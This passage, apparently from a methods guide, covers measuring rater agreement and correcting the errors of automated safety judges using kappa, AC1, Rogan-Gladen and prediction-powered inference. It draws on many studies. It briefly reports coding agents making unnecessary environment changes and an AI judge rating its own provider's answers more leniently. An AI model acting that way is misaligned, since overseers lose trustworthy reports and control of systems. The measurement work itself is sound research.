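*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for AI coding agents in which the items are whole agent runs rather than answers. Three people labelled 200 runs for several kinds of misbehaviour, and Do and colleagues compared their majority labels with those of three AI judges. One of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the human label on 98% of runs both for unnecessary changes to the computing environment, such as installing packages, and for wasting computing resources, but kappa was −0.01 in both cases.

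With 200 runs and only four disagreements, kappa can be negative only if the judge and the human raters never flagged the same run. Gemini-3-Flash and the human raters also never flagged the same run for environment changes or for wasted resources. It matched the human labels on 92.5% of runs for environment changes and 93.5% for wasted resources, with kappas of −0.01 and −0.02. Do and colleagues chose Gemini-3-Flash as the benchmark's judge and used its labels to find that agents made unnecessary environment changes in up to 53% of runs in one group of tasks.

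Do and colleagues, citing Feinstein and Cicchetti, attribute the low kappas for these two kinds of misbehaviour mainly to rarity. This explanation is reasonable, because the human raters can have flagged at most three runs for either kind. With so few, neither the low kappas nor the high percentage agreement can show whether a judge recognises a violation.

Rarity also does not explain all of the low kappas in the study. When judging whether the agent had read the right files, Gemini-3-Flash agreed with the human labels 96.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.85. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each agreed 85% of the time, with kappas of 0.08 and −0.01. All three judges were compared with the same human labels on the same runs, so the difference must come from the judges.

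In the third study, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate individual criticisms that human and AI reviewers made of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Two scientists independently judged whether each of 568 criticisms by human reviewers was correct. They agreed on 84.7%, with a kappa of 0.12 and an AC1 of 0.81. Because most criticisms were correct, Kim and colleagues treat the low kappa as an instance of the paradox and use AC1 as their main measure. For human and AI criticisms combined, AC1 is 0.82, which they call "almost perfect" agreement.

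The published figures imply that about 10% of the ratings were "not correct" and that agreement on this label was about 0.20, the same as for unsafe answers in the safer set. For 340 criticisms written by AI reviewers, observed agreement (87.6%) and AC1 (0.84) were only slightly higher than for the human ones, but kappa was 0.47 and agreement on "not correct" was about 0.5. AC1 barely changed even though the scientists agreed much more on which AI criticisms were wrong than on which human ones were.

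The instructions told the scientists to choose "not correct" if they had even a slight doubt, and no training session settled how much doubt was enough, which may explain the disagreement. The rare label also affects the study's results. Kim and colleagues report that 92.3% of criticisms from the top-rated human reviewers were correct, compared with 81.9% to 86.2% for the three AI reviewers, and the gap comes entirely from criticisms that a scientist marked "not correct".

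### What to report alongside kappa

A kappa of 0.16 could come from the safer set, where the raters agree on 92% of answers, or from a balanced set, where they agree on only 58%. In the balanced set, they can hardly tell safe answers from unsafe ones, and a developer would need to rewrite the guidelines. In the safer set, they agree on nearly all the safe answers but seldom on the unsafe ones, so it might be enough to have a third person check the 18 answers that at least one rater flagged.

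The full table of labels lets a reader tell these cases apart and calculate any of the measures above. With two labels, the table has only four numbers. With more labels, it also shows which ones the raters confuse.

If there is no room for the table, a paper can instead report the number of items, each rater's label rates and the agreement on each label, which are enough to reconstruct it. In the safer set, each rater flagged 10 of 200 answers and agreement on unsafe answers was 0.20, so they shared 0.20 × 20 / 2 = 2 flags, and the other cells follow by subtraction. The counts also show how little evidence there is about the rare label. The formula from Fleiss and colleagues gives a 95% confidence interval for kappa of 0.76 to 0.92 for the balanced set, but roughly −0.08 to 0.40 for the safer one.

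## How far people agree on safety and factuality, and what disagreement means

Model A's two raters reached a kappa of 0.65 on 200 answers. Recent studies of safety and factuality labels report coefficients from about 0.1 to above 0.9, so 0.65 is unremarkable.

### Safety labels

Some of the highest agreement on safety comes from Uni-SafeBench, a benchmark for models that both interpret and generate images. In *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026) had three people with a background in AI safety use written definitions to give each of 2,939 responses two labels. Fleiss' kappa was 0.81 for contextual safety, which the raters judged from the response together with the user's request, and 0.69 for intrinsic safety, which they judged from the output alone.

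Agreement on intrinsic safety was lowest for edited images, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.63 between pairs of raters. A request to make someone look injured may change only a few details of a photo, so a rater who sees only the result has to guess what the change means. Comparing the overall kappas for intrinsic and contextual safety doesn't isolate how much seeing the request helps, because contextual safety has an extra label for explicit refusals, which are easy to recognise and probably raise agreement.

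Agreement can also vary a lot between datasets that ask much the same question. Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, re-analysed three older hate speech datasets, using posts with exactly three human labels:

| Dataset | Posts | Hateful by majority vote | Unanimous | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETESTS (Spanish) | 9,906 | 26% | 87% | 0.78 |
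| HateXplain (English) | 20,109 | 29% | 69% | 0.51 |
| Measuring Hate Speech (English) | 9,133 | 26% | 70% | 0.50 |

Hateful posts are about equally common in all three datasets, so prevalence does not explain the gap. The datasets differ in language, raters and instructions, and the comparison can't show which of these differences matter. How researchers process the labels also matters. HateXplain's raters could choose "normal", "offensive" or "hate speech", and Piot and colleagues merged "normal" with "offensive". They also dropped every post in Measuring Hate Speech that any rater had called unclear, which probably raised that dataset's kappa.

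Some published agreement coefficients cover only the labels with the highest agreement. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) paid 34 crowd workers to label 1,000 posts about the 2024 US election for five kinds of harmful content, with three workers per post. The Krippendorff's alpha they report for the workers, 0.62, is the average for the best set of labels in each category. Across all sets, the mean alpha was 0.21 for sensationalism, 0.18 for hate speech, 0.15 for speculation and 0.11 for satire.

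Each set covered only 25 posts, so luck explains much of the best set's agreement. The workers agreed most about conspiracy theories, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.43. At that level of agreement, the standard error of one pair's kappa on 25 posts is about 0.25. Rarity partly explains the low alphas for hate speech and satire, where pairs of workers matched on 91% and 92% of posts, but not the low alpha for sensationalism, where they matched on only 68%.

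### Factuality labels

People agree well on whether a short answer is correct. For *Consistency Is the Key* (2025), two people each labelled 150 answers from each of three question sets. Their labels matched on 88% to 96% of the answers, and Cohen's kappa was 0.91, 0.78 and 0.76. With 150 answers, the 95% confidence interval for the lowest kappa runs from about 0.66 to 0.86.

Long answers are harder to rate because raters must compare each claim with evidence. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two people checked claims from long answers against up to ten web search results and, for biographies, up to ten Wikipedia passages. They could answer "cannot tell from evidence", so they did not have to give a verdict on claims the search results did not cover. The study then checked an automatic labelling method against the answers that both people gave. These shared answers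 matched 97% of the method's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. Excluding disputed claims gives a cleaner answer key, but probably also removes many of the hardest claims.

Two raters can also agree and both be wrong. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites a finding by Hosking and colleagues that an assertive tone can affect how many factual errors people notice. A confident answer that misleads both raters in the same way raises their agreement while making them less accurate.

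Health answers involve both fact and judgement. HealthBench is a benchmark in which physicians decide whether a model's answer meets a written criterion, such as whether it seeks missing information. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these decisions by 186 physicians. The decisions cover 29,511 cases, each a combination of a question, an answer and a criterion, and 94% of the cases were judged by exactly two physicians.

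The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so they would disagree by chance on about 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35% of cases. Kappa is therefore roughly 1 − 0.225/0.354 = 0.36, far below the values for short factual answers. The physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on those in between.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

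Specialists who practise together beforehand can still disagree badly. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate AI answers to messages about mental health. The researchers wrote 90 messages covering ten risks, such as encouraging suicidal thoughts or going along with delusions, and varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered all 90, which gave 360 answers.

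The psychiatrists did not know which model had written each answer. They scored the answers from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, two about harm and six about quality, using a rubric that described every score. Before scoring, they spent 90 minutes discussing the rubric and practising on other answers. The table shows each rater's average score and the intraclass correlation for a single rater.

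| Factor | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 |
| Likelihood of harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 |
| Severity of harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 |
| Empathy | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 |
| Practical advice and encouragement | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 |
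| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 |

The intraclass correlation for all factors pooled was 0.269 (95% confidence interval 0.245 to 0.293). Jafari and colleagues treat anything below 0.40 as poor. Averaging the three psychiatrists' scores would raise it to 0.525. The pooled value is higher than those for six of the eight factors, probably because pooling counts differences between factors as differences between items. The values for harm may understate how well the raters agreed, because most answers scored near the top of that scale and left few differences for the raters to agree on. A rare label lowers kappa in a similar way.

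Earlier research also found poor agreement among psychiatrists. In the 2013 field trials of DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, kappa for major depression was only 0.28, even though the clinicians could talk to the patients.

Jafari and colleagues say that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and the results broadly support this, since seven of the ten most disputed answers concerned those topics. On average, however, disagreement was marginally higher for answers that might reinforce hallucinations. The scores for those answers differed from their mean by an average of 0.602 points, compared with 0.598 for suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD, the lowest. With 36 answers per risk, the order at the top could easily change.

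In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists explained what they had looked for. Rater A asked first whether an answer could hurt someone and was fairly lenient if it could not. Rater B cared most about whether the user would go on to seek help, because a safe but cold answer might make them close the chat. Rater C stressed the user's cultural background and wanted the model to say outright that it was an AI, not a professional.

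The raters disagreed most about boundaries. Rater C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 because they lacked that reminder. Rater A was satisfied if an answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Rater C gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 answers that rater A gave a 4.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists hold different but defensible clinical philosophies, and they doubt that more training or discussion would help. The raters had already practised together, and longer discussion might only make them conform. Agreement would also require someone to give up a considered position, and there may be no correct answer. Rater B noted that no objective test exists for a good response.

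The rubric may explain more of the disagreement than Jafari and colleagues suggest. A score of 2 for boundaries means the answer has no disclaimer and strays into diagnosis or treatment plans. A 4 means it states its role clearly and recommends professional care where needed. An answer that recommends a doctor but doesn't say it comes from an AI fits half of each description. Raters A and C may have disagreed partly about which half should decide the score. Asking separately about the disclaimer and the recommendation would show how much of the disagreement is about values.

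Jafari and colleagues also seem to misread rater C's high harm scores as a sign that rater C saw more danger than the others, which would fit a consistently strict outlook. In the rubric, however, a 5 for severity means no foreseeable harm, so rater C judged the answers to be the least harmful. Without boundaries and empathy, rater C's average would be 4.0, higher than rater B's 3.8, so rater C was very demanding on those two factors but not strict in general.

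### DICES and differences between groups

Three raters are too few to show whether different groups of people judge safety differently. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had the same 123 people in the United States label all 350 conversations in one part of the dataset. In each conversation, someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply, and the raters judged the chatbot's last reply. In another part, 60 to 70 raters from India and the United States labeled each of 990 conversations.

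The raters answered 16 questions about each of the 350 conversations, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, their overall verdict on that conversation was unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 raters for poor work, which left 104 raters and 36,400 verdicts. 33% of the verdicts were unsafe and 6% were unsure.

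Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 combinations of age and ethnicity. The final pool included 21 Asian, 23 Black, 22 Latino, 25 white and 13 multiracial raters. Which group agreed most among themselves depends on the measure. Latino raters had significantly higher agreement than the others on a measure of inter-rater reliability. White raters had the highest agreement, and multiracial raters the lowest, by the share who chose the most popular label. The second measure does not correct for chance agreement, so a group that calls nearly everything safe will score high on it.

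The gap between the public and experts is easier to interpret. One of the company's safety experts also labelled each conversation, and five others checked the label. The expert label differed from the raters' majority on 34% of the conversations. The expert said unsafe and the majority said safe on 30% of all conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. The unsafe rate for the same replies would therefore be 26 percentage points higher with the experts' labels than with the majority's, compared with a reported difference of 5 points between models A and B.

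### Four causes of disagreement

Low agreement can come from careless raters, unclear instructions, ambiguous items or different values, and each calls for a different remedy.

Simple checks can catch the most obvious carelessness. Aroyo and colleagues looked for raters who worked suspiciously fast or gave every conversation the same label. In the election study, Wang and colleagues found that some workers answered "true" or "false" to everything until the researchers restricted the task to workers with a good record. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, one rater made corrections after a check for blank and contradictory labels. None of these checks would catch a rater who is conscientious but tired.

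When instructions are unclear, raters answer different questions. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, had 637 people judge 1,000 AI-generated images and analysed their 5,372 comments. On average, people thought the images more harmful to others than to themselves, so if raters are asked only whether an image is harmful, their answers will depend on whom they have in mind. Raters also objected to distorted faces and to images that did not match the prompt, which the task's categories of bias, sex and violence did not cover.

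Some items are ambiguous no matter how clear the instructions are. One prompt in the image study asked for red paint over a sleeping man. Raters marked the image as violent 28 times and as not harmful 4 times, and several commented that people who had not seen the prompt would mistake the paint for blood.

Borgohain and Mariathas measured how much missing information affects rater agreement, using HealthBench questions that other physicians had already sorted by what made them uncertain. The raters disagreed on 28.0% of cases where context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and 13.4% of cases where medicine has no settled answer. They apparently found it harder to agree on how to handle a patient they knew too little about than on how to handle an open medical question.

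Borgohain and Mariathas stress that these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, which understates the effect. The 8,526 cases they examined included about 1,640 disagreements. If the 3,420 cases with missing or unclear information had the same disagreement rate as the cases with no uncertainty, there would be about 500 fewer disagreements, a drop of 31%. This assumes that the missing information caused the extra disagreement.

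If raters disagree because their values differ, their labels should differ consistently, even on clear items. HealthBench shows little sign of this, since differences in physicians' overall strictness account for only 2.4% of the variation in their labels. In the election study, by contrast, conservative workers used "hate speech" more often and "speculation" less often than liberal ones. But only six of the 34 workers were conservative, and the tests treated about 3,000 labels as independent observations, so one or two unusual people could have produced the result.

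### Telling the causes apart

The best way to separate random error from a difference in standards is to have the same people label the same items again. Suppose model A's two raters share one standard but each mislabels a random 4% of answers. They would disagree on 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 = 7.7% of the answers, or about 15 of the 200, close to the 16 they actually disagreed on. If they relabelled everything a month later, each would also contradict about 15 of their own earlier labels.

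If the two raters had different standards instead, each would repeat nearly all of their own labels, and they would disagree on mostly the same 16 answers as before. If the answers were ambiguous, the raters would change some of their labels, but mostly on the same few answers. Careless mistakes would be scattered across both easy and hard answers.

Experts can be inconsistent with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a 2017 study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice. For atypia, a borderline diagnosis, they repeated their own verdict only 53% of the time. No physician in HealthBench graded the same case twice, and no psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study rated an answer twice, so neither study shows how much of its disagreement would also appear if the same rater judged the same item on another day.

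The direction of disagreements can help show whether raters apply different standards, and checking it requires no new labels. Model A's two raters disagreed on 16 answers, with one stricter on 10 and the other on 6. If both were equally strict, a split at least this uneven would occur about 45% of the time, so there is no evidence that their standards differ. Among the psychiatrists, rater A scored higher than rater C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%, a pattern that random errors would not produce.

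An evaluator can test the instructions by rewriting them and having new raters apply each version to the same items. People who have already discussed the items may agree out of politeness or habit. In HealthBench, the choice of criterion explains at most 7% of the variation in disagreement, so rewriting a few bad criteria would probably not help much. Rewriting all of them could still help if they are about equally vague.

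A difference between groups of raters is good evidence of different values only if it appears again with other raters and other items. Even then, the groups may differ in what they know. For example, someone who recognises an insult aimed at their own community may correctly label a post that others mislabel.

### The case against majority labels

Most evaluations merge the labels for each item by majority vote. Critics argue that this destroys information, and their argument has four premises:

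1. Raters sometimes disagree because an item is ambiguous or because they have different values, and not because one of them made a mistake.
2. In those cases, the way the votes split is information about the item, such as how disputed it is and who objects to it.
3. A majority label does not show how the votes split.
4. People who train models or decide which answers need human review would sometimes act differently if they knew the split.

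The third premise is true. The first is the most open to challenge, because few studies have the repeat labels needed to rule out error. The psychiatrists' dispute over boundaries is reasonable evidence for the first premise, even if the rubric made the dispute worse.

A small group can lose every vote even if its members all agree. If all 13 multiracial raters in DICES and 36 of the other 91 raters call a reply unsafe, that is 49 votes out of 104, and the reply counts as safe by majority vote. Averaging can also produce a judgment that neither of two raters made. Two psychiatrists, raters A and C, scored an answer 4 and 2 for boundaries. The average is 3, which in the rubric describes an answer with a partial disclaimer that is still slightly too directive.

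Defenders of majority labels reply that a safety policy needs one decision, because a model either answers a request or refuses it, and a developer either releases a model or holds it back. They add that raters should apply a written rule, regardless of their own opinion of the answer. They expect trained raters with a clear rule to converge, and they treat any remaining disagreement as error, which voting reduces. If three raters each mislabel a random 10% of items, their majority label is wrong on only 2.8%.

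How much trained raters agree depends on the rule they apply. Uni-SafeBench's raters reached an agreement of 0.81 with written definitions, while the psychiatrists agreed poorly despite a detailed rubric and a practice session. Raters have much less to interpret when they judge whether an answer contains instructions for making a weapon than when they judge whether a model is clear enough about its limits.

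Majority voting also works well only when raters disagree because some of them made mistakes. When they disagree because of their values, adding raters makes the result less likely to reflect the minority's view. Suppose that 40% of people would call an answer unsafe because of their values. A vote of three randomly chosen people would label it unsafe 35% of the time, but a vote of 101 would do so only about 2% of the time.

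The reply shows that someone must eventually choose a single label, but this is no reason to discard the individual votes. In the earlier example with three raters, model A's unsafe rate is 9% if all three must agree, 12% by majority vote and 18% if one vote is enough. A developer might reasonably want one vote to be enough for answers about suicide but require a majority for rude jokes. The developer needs the individual votes to do this, because the majority labels can only give the 12% figure.

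Even when raters agree on how to apply a written rule, the dispute about values remains, because somebody had to decide what the rule says. The experts who labelled the DICES conversations also write guidelines for the company's raters. Raters trained on those guidelines might agree almost perfectly with each other and still call many replies unsafe that most of the 104 people considered safe.

Jafari and colleagues propose that experts state their clinical approach before rating and that a person review the most disputed answers. They would keep ordinary averages for factors on which raters agree well enough. By their minimum of 0.40, the average of the three psychiatrists' scores is acceptable for six of the eight factors but not for boundaries or the likelihood of harm.

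## How errors by automated judges distort reported rates

Evaluators often defend an automated judge by reporting how often it agrees with people, but agreement does not show which way the judge errs. Suppose people have established that 24 of a model's 200 answers are unsafe. A lenient judge flags 14 of them and no safe answers, while a strict judge flags all 24 and also 10 safe answers. Both agree with people on 190 answers, or 95%, yet the lenient judge reports an unsafe rate of 7% and the strict judge 17%.

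Sensitivity and specificity measure the two kinds of error separately. Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of truly safe answers that it passes. The lenient judge has a sensitivity of 58% (14 of 24) and a specificity of 100%. The strict judge has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 94% (166 of 176).

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six judges of attack results. It reports each judge's false positive rate (1 − specificity) because false positives directly inflate the attack success rate.

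A judge's sensitivity and specificity can vary with the model whose outputs it grades. For example, a judge may recognise a one-line refusal as safe but flag an answer that discusses a poison in order to warn about it. It would then have a higher specificity for a model that refuses bluntly than for one that explains. An evaluator therefore has to measure both figures on outputs from the models under test.

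### From the true rate to the reported rate

If p is the true unsafe rate, the judge's flags consist of the unsafe answers it catches and the safe answers it wrongly flags:

reported rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

If a judge with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity grades 1,000 answers from a model with a true unsafe rate of 10%, it correctly flags 90 of the 100 unsafe answers and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 safe ones, so the reported rate is 18%. For 1,000 answers from a model with a true rate of 5%, it correctly flags 45 of the 50 unsafe answers and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 safe ones. The reported rate is then 14%, and more than two-thirds of the flags are false alarms.

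The judge's errors shrink the gap between the two models' unsafe-answer rates from 5 percentage points to 4. When a judge has the same error rates for both models, the reported gap equals the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.8 here. The relative difference shrinks more. The safer model's true rate is 50% lower than the other model's, but its reported rate is only 22% lower.

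The reported rates still rank the models correctly as long as the judge's error rates are the same for both. But suppose specificity falls from 90% to 85% on the second model's style of answer. That model's reported rate becomes 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.15 = 18.75%, so it looks worse than the first model even though it is safer. A fall to about 86% would be enough to make the two look equal.

A judge can also understate the unsafe rate. The two kinds of error cancel out when

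p = (1 − specificity) / ((1 − sensitivity) + (1 − specificity))

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that a judge overstates true rates below a certain point and understates those above it. For a judge that correctly labels 90% of safe responses and 90% of unsafe ones, the point is 50%, so that judge would overstate nearly any realistic unsafe rate. For a lenient judge that misses some unsafe responses but never flags safe ones, the point is 0%, so that judge understates every rate above 0%.

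### Correcting the reported rate

Rogan and Gladen published a correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It inverts the formula for the reported rate. Collecting the terms that contain p gives

reported rate = p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Subtracting the last term and dividing then gives

p = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

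The corrected rate for the first model is (0.18 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 = 10%. For the second model, where the judge's specificity is 85%, it is (0.1875 + 0.85 − 1) / 0.75 = 5%. An evaluator who assumed a specificity of 90% for the second model too would get 10.9%, and the second model would still wrongly appear to have the higher rate.

The denominator is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags safe and unsafe answers at the same rate. When J is 0, the reported rate contains no information about p, so the correction needs a judge that does better than chance, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out. A small J also magnifies errors in the reported rate. If J is 0.2, an error of 1 point in the reported rate becomes an error of 5 points in the corrected one.

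The correction can also reveal that a judge's measured error rates do not apply to the outputs it scored. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested their group of judge models on 859 human-labelled responses. The group missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. With those error rates, it would report an unsafe rate of at least 37.9%, even for a perfectly safe model. On the benchmark, however, it reported 11.08% for plain prompts and 18.65% under attack, and the correction would make both rates negative.

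The judge must therefore have wrongly flagged far fewer safe responses on the benchmark than in the test. The test responses came from only 15 original prompts, compared with 264 in the benchmark, and from a different set of models. Maple and colleagues deserve credit for publishing the judge's error rates, but readers cannot use them to work out how far the reported rates are from the truth.

### How uncertain is the corrected rate?

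Evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a limited number of human labels, and errors in those estimates carry over into the corrected rate. Suppose a judge scores 2,000 answers and flags 18% of them. People label another 200 randomly chosen answers from the same model and find 20 unsafe. The judge flags 18 of those 20 and passes 162 of the 180 safe ones, so its estimated sensitivity and specificity are both 90% and the corrected rate is 10%.

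Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate, which is the square of its standard error:

variance = [r(1 − r)/n + (1 − p)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + p² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J²

Here r is the reported rate, n is the number of answers the judge scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of safe and unsafe answers in the human-labelled sample. In the example, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 16%. Treating sensitivity and specificity as known would drop the second and third terms and give an interval of 8% to 12%, which is far too narrow. An interval around the uncorrected 18% would run from 16% to 20% and exclude the true rate.

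Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with error rates of 10% and 30%. Intervals around its raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few true rates where the errors canceled. Their corrected intervals, which include small adjustments for limited samples, contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

Even if the judge scored an unlimited number of answers, the standard error would only fall from 2.9 to 2.7 points, because about three-quarters of the variance comes from the estimate of specificity. Using a balanced human-labelled set of 100 safe and 100 unsafe answers instead of a random one would raise the standard error to 3.6 points, because the balanced set has fewer safe answers.

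The 200 human labels alone would give an estimate of 10% with a standard error of 2.1 points, so in this example the evaluator would do better to ignore the judge. Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when a corrected judge beats the human labels alone. A judge with 90% on both figures meets it only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. At a true rate of 5%, the judge would need about 96% on both.

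None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers, was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of answer quality. Neither benchmark is about safety, where low true rates make that accuracy especially hard to reach.

### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the 200 human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It doesn't use the direct evidence that 10% of those answers were unsafe. Prediction-powered inference uses the labels both to correct the judge and as direct evidence of the unsafe rate. It starts with the judge's unsafe rate on all the answers, then adds the human unsafe rate minus the judge's unsafe rate on the 200 human-labelled answers.

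Suppose people had flagged 22 of the 200 answers in the sample (11%) and the judge had flagged 40 (20%). The judge would then overstate the sample's rate by 9 points, so the estimate for the model would be 18% minus 9 points, or 9%. Starting from the human labels gives the same result. The judge flagged 20% of the sample but only 18% of the 2,000 other answers, which suggests that the sample was slightly worse than usual, so the human rate of 11% should be lowered by 2 points to 9%.

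With an inaccurate judge, that 2-point adjustment is partly noise. A refined version called PPI++ therefore gives it a weight, λ:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other answers − judge's rate in the sample)

A weight of 0 uses the human labels alone, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. The best weight for this judge is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 10%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) explains that the best weight approaches 0 as J approaches 0. With a useless judge, PPI++ therefore relies on the human labels, whereas the Rogan-Gladen correction divides by a number close to zero.

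The table compares the methods when the judge scores 90% on both figures, the true unsafe rate is 10%, and there are 2,000 judge labels and 200 human labels on a random sample.

| Method | Expected estimate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 18% | 0.9 |
| Human labels alone | 10% | 2.1 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 10% | 2.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference, weight 1 | 10% | 2.3 |
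| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 10% | 1.7 |

An evaluator without a judge would need about 310 human labels to reach a standard error of 1.7 points, so the judge saves about 110 human labels, a modest saving for 2,000 extra judge labels. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also compares the two approaches for AI judges and, according to Fiedler, shows that PPI++ is more precise when there are only two possible labels.

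Prediction-powered inference needs human labels on a representative sample of the outputs. Its estimate becomes biased if the evaluator deliberately adds unsafe answers to the sample or reuses labels of a less safe model's answers. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction stays valid in such cases, provided that the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on the labeled answers as on the answers being evaluated.

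Kim and colleagues, who studied AI reviewers of scientific papers, had GPT-5.4 decide whether two reviewers had made similar criticisms, for 65,704 pairs. When tested on 164 pairs with known labels, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. Their correction for these errors assumes constant error rates, as they acknowledge. Their confidence intervals include the uncertainty in both figures, which matters because three mistakes in 94 are compatible with a false positive rate anywhere from about 1% to 9%.

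### When the judge treats two models differently

Fiedler found a real case in which a judge's errors reversed the ranking of two models. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, labeled answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B as correct or incorrect. The questions came from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with an answer key. The same formulas apply to these labels as to safe and unsafe.

In biology, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but it scored 12.7 and 11.5 points lower on the two judges' raw labels. Both judges were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma 3 (J = 0.09 and 0.18) and better at it for Qwen 2.5 (J = 0.38 and 0.53).

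Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates made the result worse, giving gaps of −33.0 and −21.8 points with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model removed this false confidence but produced intervals about 100 points wide. PPI++ put the models in the right order but overstated Gemma 3's lead, estimating it at 14.9 and 13.7 points. When J is this low, PPI++ relies mostly on the sample with known answers. The overestimate may therefore come from one unlucky sample, and the two similar results aren't independent evidence of a flaw in the method.

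In mathematics, J was between 0.40 and 0.67, and the difference in J between the models was small enough to be chance. The true gap between the models was only 0.3 points, but the raw labels put Gemma 3 behind by 4.6 and 3.8 points, and the shared correction put it behind by 8.9 and 5.7. All four intervals excluded zero. Failing to find a difference in the judge's error rates is therefore weak evidence that they are equal, especially when the models' true rates are close.

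A judge might also favour answers from its own provider's models. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, cut off the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and had four models answer. An answer counted as unsafe if it gave confident advice as though nothing were missing. The same four models then judged all the answers.

GPT-5.5 judged 14% of its own answers unsafe, while the other three judges rated an average of 30% of them unsafe. GPT-5.5 ranked second of the four models when it was the only judge, but third, close to last place, when only judges from other providers scored each model.

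Part of the gap arises because GPT-5.5 was the most lenient judge overall. After adjusting for this, Afrasyab estimates that GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers by about 10 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. For all four providers combined, the effect has a p-value of 0.04 (1/24), the lowest the test could give, because it compares the real pairing of judges and models with all 24 possible pairings. Each provider had only one model in the study, so a judge may simply prefer a familiar style.

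The study's comparison with human raters is more worrying. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, who is also a physician, labelled 50 of the answers, and their majority called 23 unsafe (46%). Treating that majority as the truth gives these figures for the judges:

| Judge | Agreement with the majority | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66% | 30% | 96% | 16% |
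| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% | 30% | 89% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70% | 48% | 89% | 28% |
| Grok 4.3 | 72% | 57% | 85% | 34% |

All four judges missed so many unsafe answers that they understated the unsafe rate. GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own answers unsafe, and correcting for its errors as a judge would raise that to about 39%. But the correction depends on GPT-5.5's sensitivity, the share of unsafe answers it catches, and that estimate comes from only 23 unsafe answers, of which it caught 7. Its sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 51%, which would put the corrected rate anywhere from 87% down to 22%. The calculation therefore shows only that 14% is probably much too low.

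The correct labels are also in dispute, since the two independent clinicians agreed on only 74% of the answers. One rated 48% unsafe and the other 30%. By the more lenient clinician's standard, only GPT-5.5 was clearly too permissive.

### Judges that perform near chance on attack results

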